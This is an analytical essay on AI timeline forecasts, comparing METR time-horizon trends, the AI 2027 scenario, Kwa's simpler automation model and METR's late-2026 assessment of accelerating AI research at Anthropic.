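The table shows the time horizons that four forecasts implied for late 2026, when METR reported a horizon of about 40 hours. Where there is a range, the lower value is for September, when GPT-6 Astra already led the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, and the higher value is for November, when METR published its estimate.

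| Date of forecast | Basis | Expected 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | doubling every 212 days from 59 minutes | 6 to 8 hours |
| August 2025 | doubling every 170 days from 2 hours 17 minutes | 12 to 16 hours |
| January 2026 | median guess for the end of the year | 24 hours |
| March 2026 | revised guess for the end of the year | over 100 hours |

The August 2025 rate comes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who expected a horizon of two working weeks around the start of 2028. At the current rate, AI would reach that horizon in March 2027. When GPT-5 fell short of the eight-hour horizon he had thought plausible, he cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. A commenter asked whether he was reading too much into a single release, and the question now looks fair.

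His more demanding forecast, still unresolved, gave a 25% chance that models would succeed at 80% of month-long tasks by the start of 2028. If the best 80% horizon is now between four and eight hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach one month between March and July 2028.

Ajeya Cotra made both of the guesses from 2026. In January, she thought the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, but she raised her median to 24 in case recent growth was faster. Her 80th percentile was about 40 hours. After METR estimated Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Her new guess of over 100 hours may be somewhat high. If the 40-hour figure describes a model from September, the trend implies about 80 hours by the end of December. But METR has changed its task suite since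 she made the guess, so a difference of that size is weak evidence against it.

A much more detailed forecast, the scenario *AI 2027*, overestimated the pace of progress. In it, AI fully automates coding and then reaches superintelligence, both in 2027. Two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July they raised the figure to about 75%. At 65%, the same events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to cause further delay, not counting any help from AI itself.

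Actual progress has been faster than the seven-month doubling trend but slower than *AI 2027* predicted. The trend forecasts were too low because they used too long a doubling time. An exponential curve can still fit the data so far.

### If each doubling takes less time

*AI 2027* used an accelerating curve, on which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the next doubling takes D months and every later one takes r times as long as its predecessor. Then n doublings take

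t = D · (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

If each doubling takes r times as long as the one before, and r is below 1, infinitely many doublings fit into D / (1 − r) months, where D is the length of the first doubling in months. The next table starts from 40 hours and a first doubling of 3.6 months.

| Each doubling takes | Work-month | Work-year | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 8 months | 26 months | never |
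| the same time | 7 months | 20 months | never |
| 10% less | 7 months | 16 months | 36 months |
| 20% less | 7 months | 13 months | 18 months |

METR noted in its original study that growth must eventually speed up if AI is ever to match experts on tasks of every length. But the four curves reach a work-month within about five weeks of each other, so measurements over the next half year will hardly distinguish them.

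Forecasters therefore have to rely on arguments about when skills become general enough to carry over to much longer tasks. Greenblatt thinks this happens for people at around a few months, because someone who can run a project for a few months already has the skills to run one for years, while the skills for a one-day task are not enough for a project of several months. He expects the threshold to come later for AI. In August 2025 he gave a 10 to 15% chance that acceleration would halve the average doubling time before models could reliably do month-long tasks. He reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, put the chance at about 35%.

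The meaning of very long horizons is also unclear. METR's tasks are self-contained, but people do most months-long work with others. METR asks whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job with no feedback. The measurements can't show which, because the suite has no tasks that involve repeated exchanges with a person.

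### From a horizon to an automated programmer

A timeline model uses a trend like this to forecast when AI will reach some milestone. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has built one with 33 parameters. Its first milestone is the automated coder, which is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

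A forecaster must first decide how long a time horizon such a system would need. The model then estimates when AI will reach that horizon, accounting for growth in computing power, the shape of the horizon curve and how much AI helps its own developers.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows how much these forecasts depend on judgement. Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one. The forecasters also shortened their median doubling times to 4 and 4.5 months, and Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

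The lower requirement removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months, but a steady trend would still not reach a work-year by mid-2028. METR put the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 1 hour 10 minutes in early 2026, and a work-year of 2,000 hours is 10.7 doublings beyond that. With a doubling every four months, the trend would get there around September 2029. More than a year of the difference must come from assumptions about acceleration, for which there was almost no data.

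METR's Thomas Kwa found that changing the parameter for this acceleration could move the forecast date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. In the summer of 2026, the project began to give most weight to a different measure, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. It had concluded that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

### A timeline model without the horizon

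Kwa had already built a model that leaves the horizon out. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters and two equations:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v · (ln(C · S) − ln E))

S is software efficiency, meaning how much capability developers get from a given amount of computing power. L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. E is the level of C · S at which f reaches one half.

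The feedback comes from the term L / (1 − f). When AI can do half the tasks, people spend all their time on the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as much human work. When AI can do 99% of them, each remaining task gets a hundred times as much. The exponent α shrinks the benefit, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. With α at 0.2, near the middle of Kwa's range, doubling the labour makes research only 15% faster, and a hundredfold increase makes it 2.5 times as fast. β represents the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

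A rough calculation comes close to Kwa's median date of 2032. He assumes that S grows fivefold a year at first and C grows 2.6-fold, so their product grows 13-fold. With his middle values, f was about 38% in January 2026 and v is about 0.35. For f to reach 99%, ln(C · S) must then rise by about 14.5, which takes 5.7 years at 13-fold annual growth and gives a date in late 2031. The full model's median is later, in 2032, because slower growth in computing power after 2029 and harder research problems seem to outweigh the help from automation.

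The two most influential parameters are β and v. Kwa calls his values educated guesses, and he can't test the model on past data because AI did very little of the research before 2025. He suggests that time horizons could help estimate v if a forecaster guessed how long the tasks in AI research take and perhaps corrected for the gap between benchmarks and real work. The horizon might be useful for only this input, and only after the gap that Naam described has been measured better.

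Kwa chose conservative assumptions. In his model, AI never automates all the work, and the share it can automate doesn't accelerate on its own. He still thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published evidence that the feedback had begun. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and had interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

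The public part of the case relies on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

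Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the scores of released models alone could be read as a single jump, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise growth at the old rate. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had suggested that the jump might reflect an unusually large training run, in which case growth would slow again, or that Anthropic optimises for its internal benchmarks. The scores of unreleased models, which METR saw, fit a lasting acceleration better than a single jump. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The explanation about internal benchmarks is harder to rule out, because outsiders can't test unreleased models.

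METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Anthropic also canceled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

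The central finding therefore depends a lot on trust in METR. It took no payment from Anthropic, and according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so wishful thinking seems unlikely. METR was also willing to contradict the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) quote METR as saying that the public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration."

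METR's time horizons don't show the same speed-up, though. METR measured a doubling time of 3.6 months on its new suite, about the same as before. If the pace of progress had doubled everywhere, the doubling time should have fallen to about 1.8 months, and a time horizon of one work-year would be ten months away instead of 20. The estimate for all developers, a 1.4-fold speed-up, would imply a doubling time of about 2.6 months. OpenAI's scores on the public index rose by 16 points in about 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, also close to the earlier trend of 14 points a year.

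The acceleration may be specific to Anthropic, or too recent to have changed a trend fitted over several years. Until it appears in measured horizons, 3.6 months is a better basis for extrapolation than 1.8.

### How much faster the researchers must be working

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the rate of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes from more training compute and better software, and the growth in compute has not sped up. If compute used to provide half of all progress, software must now improve three times as fast for the total to double, or 2.5 times as fast if compute provided a third.

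Better software in turn requires both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, a given speed-up in software requires the square of that speed-up in labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty about AI's contribution and uses a software speed-up of two to three times, which requires a labour speed-up of four to nine times. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she settles on a labour speed-up of roughly ten times. Anthropic staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up.

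The result is sensitive to how much faster overall progress has become. Suppose progress is 1.4 times as fast, AI accounts for 80% of the increase, and compute used to provide half of all progress. Then AI makes software improve about 1.6 times as fast, and the labour speed-up needed for that is less than threefold.

Kwa's model points in the opposite direction because it gives labour a smaller role. With α at 0.2, improving software 2.5 times as fast would require a hundredfold speed-up in labour, which nobody reports. With α at 0.35, the top of his range, the required speed-up falls to 14-fold, close to the staff's estimate. So either labour matters more than Kwa thought likely, or AI has contributed less than METR's headline figure suggests.

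The staff's estimate is itself doubtful. In Kwa's formula, a twelvefold speed-up means that AI can do about 92% of the researchers' old work, but Anthropic estimated that Claude led only 26% of its research and development in August. Claude can help a lot with tasks it doesn't lead, but the gap between the two figures is large. The developers in METR's first trial also believed that AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

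### The AI Futures Project's November forecast

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted METR's finding into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. (Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to 1 gives about the same number.) Actual progress was therefore five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure, although it had been behind on most others. Even in the project's most aggressive forecast from August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

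The forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. They consider this milestone reached when a company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human team without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

To revise the full model, the forecasters kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. This changed the median date for the superhuman researcher to February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The full model's dates moved later when the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, because futures that matched the November figure alone tended to have faster growth.

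This filtering is a weak basis for forecasting a date. If a model gave an event less than a 4% chance and the event happened, the few simulations that predicted it may have done so for the wrong reasons. The forecasters acknowledge that their model was wrong and that they have only preliminary ideas about why. Several of the simple methods also rely on Anthropic's data, such as staff reports of their own speed-up and the share of work at each level of automation. An error in how Anthropic measures its progress would affect many of the forecasts at once.

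In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) accepts the shorter timelines but is less sure that progress will keep accelerating once AI does all the research. He divides the feedback loop into three links: better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. METR's report made him much more confident in the first link, but it changed his mind less about whether labour alone can drive research when chips are limited.

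A twofold speed-up without extra chips shows that a shortage of computing power doesn't cancel every gain in labour, but the shortage could still become serious at a five- or tenfold speed-up. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so researchers would have to wait for bigger training runs to find them. Davidson thinks full automation would make progress two to three times as fast even if it didn't set off a runaway acceleration.

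### What could slow the growth

Reinforcement learning probably drove much of the fast growth since 2024, but its share of computing power can't keep rising. A company that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can raise that share tenfold and then several times more. After that, the compute it uses for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as its total training compute. Greenblatt also warned in 2025 that more reinforcement learning on the same underlying model may bring diminishing returns.

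If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months until they reach a work-month, and every seven months after that, they would reach a work-year in about 32 months, in mid-2029. At the faster pace throughout, they would get there in about 20 months. METR's November trend showed no sign of such a slowdown. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

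Work that nobody can check quickly may be a more lasting obstacle. METR's finding at Anthropic covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that progress on messier work may not have sped up. By Kwa's formula, if people still have to do 20% of the research themselves, AI can make their labour at most five times as productive, however good it gets at the other 80%. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

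Companies could also choose to slow down, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for in September. Forecasters can't predict such a decision from the trend in time horizons, and the AI Futures Project deliberately doesn't account for a slowdown in its forecast dates.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. They also see a large and growing gap between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right about organisations, most companies would take years to reorganise around a work-month horizon even if it arrived on schedule in 2027, because they would have to decide who checks the work and who is responsible for mistakes.

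This argument applies less to AI research. The feedback in the fastest forecasts requires only a few companies to reorganise, and those companies have already reorganised more than most. Even at Anthropic, though, agents often have to wait for a person.
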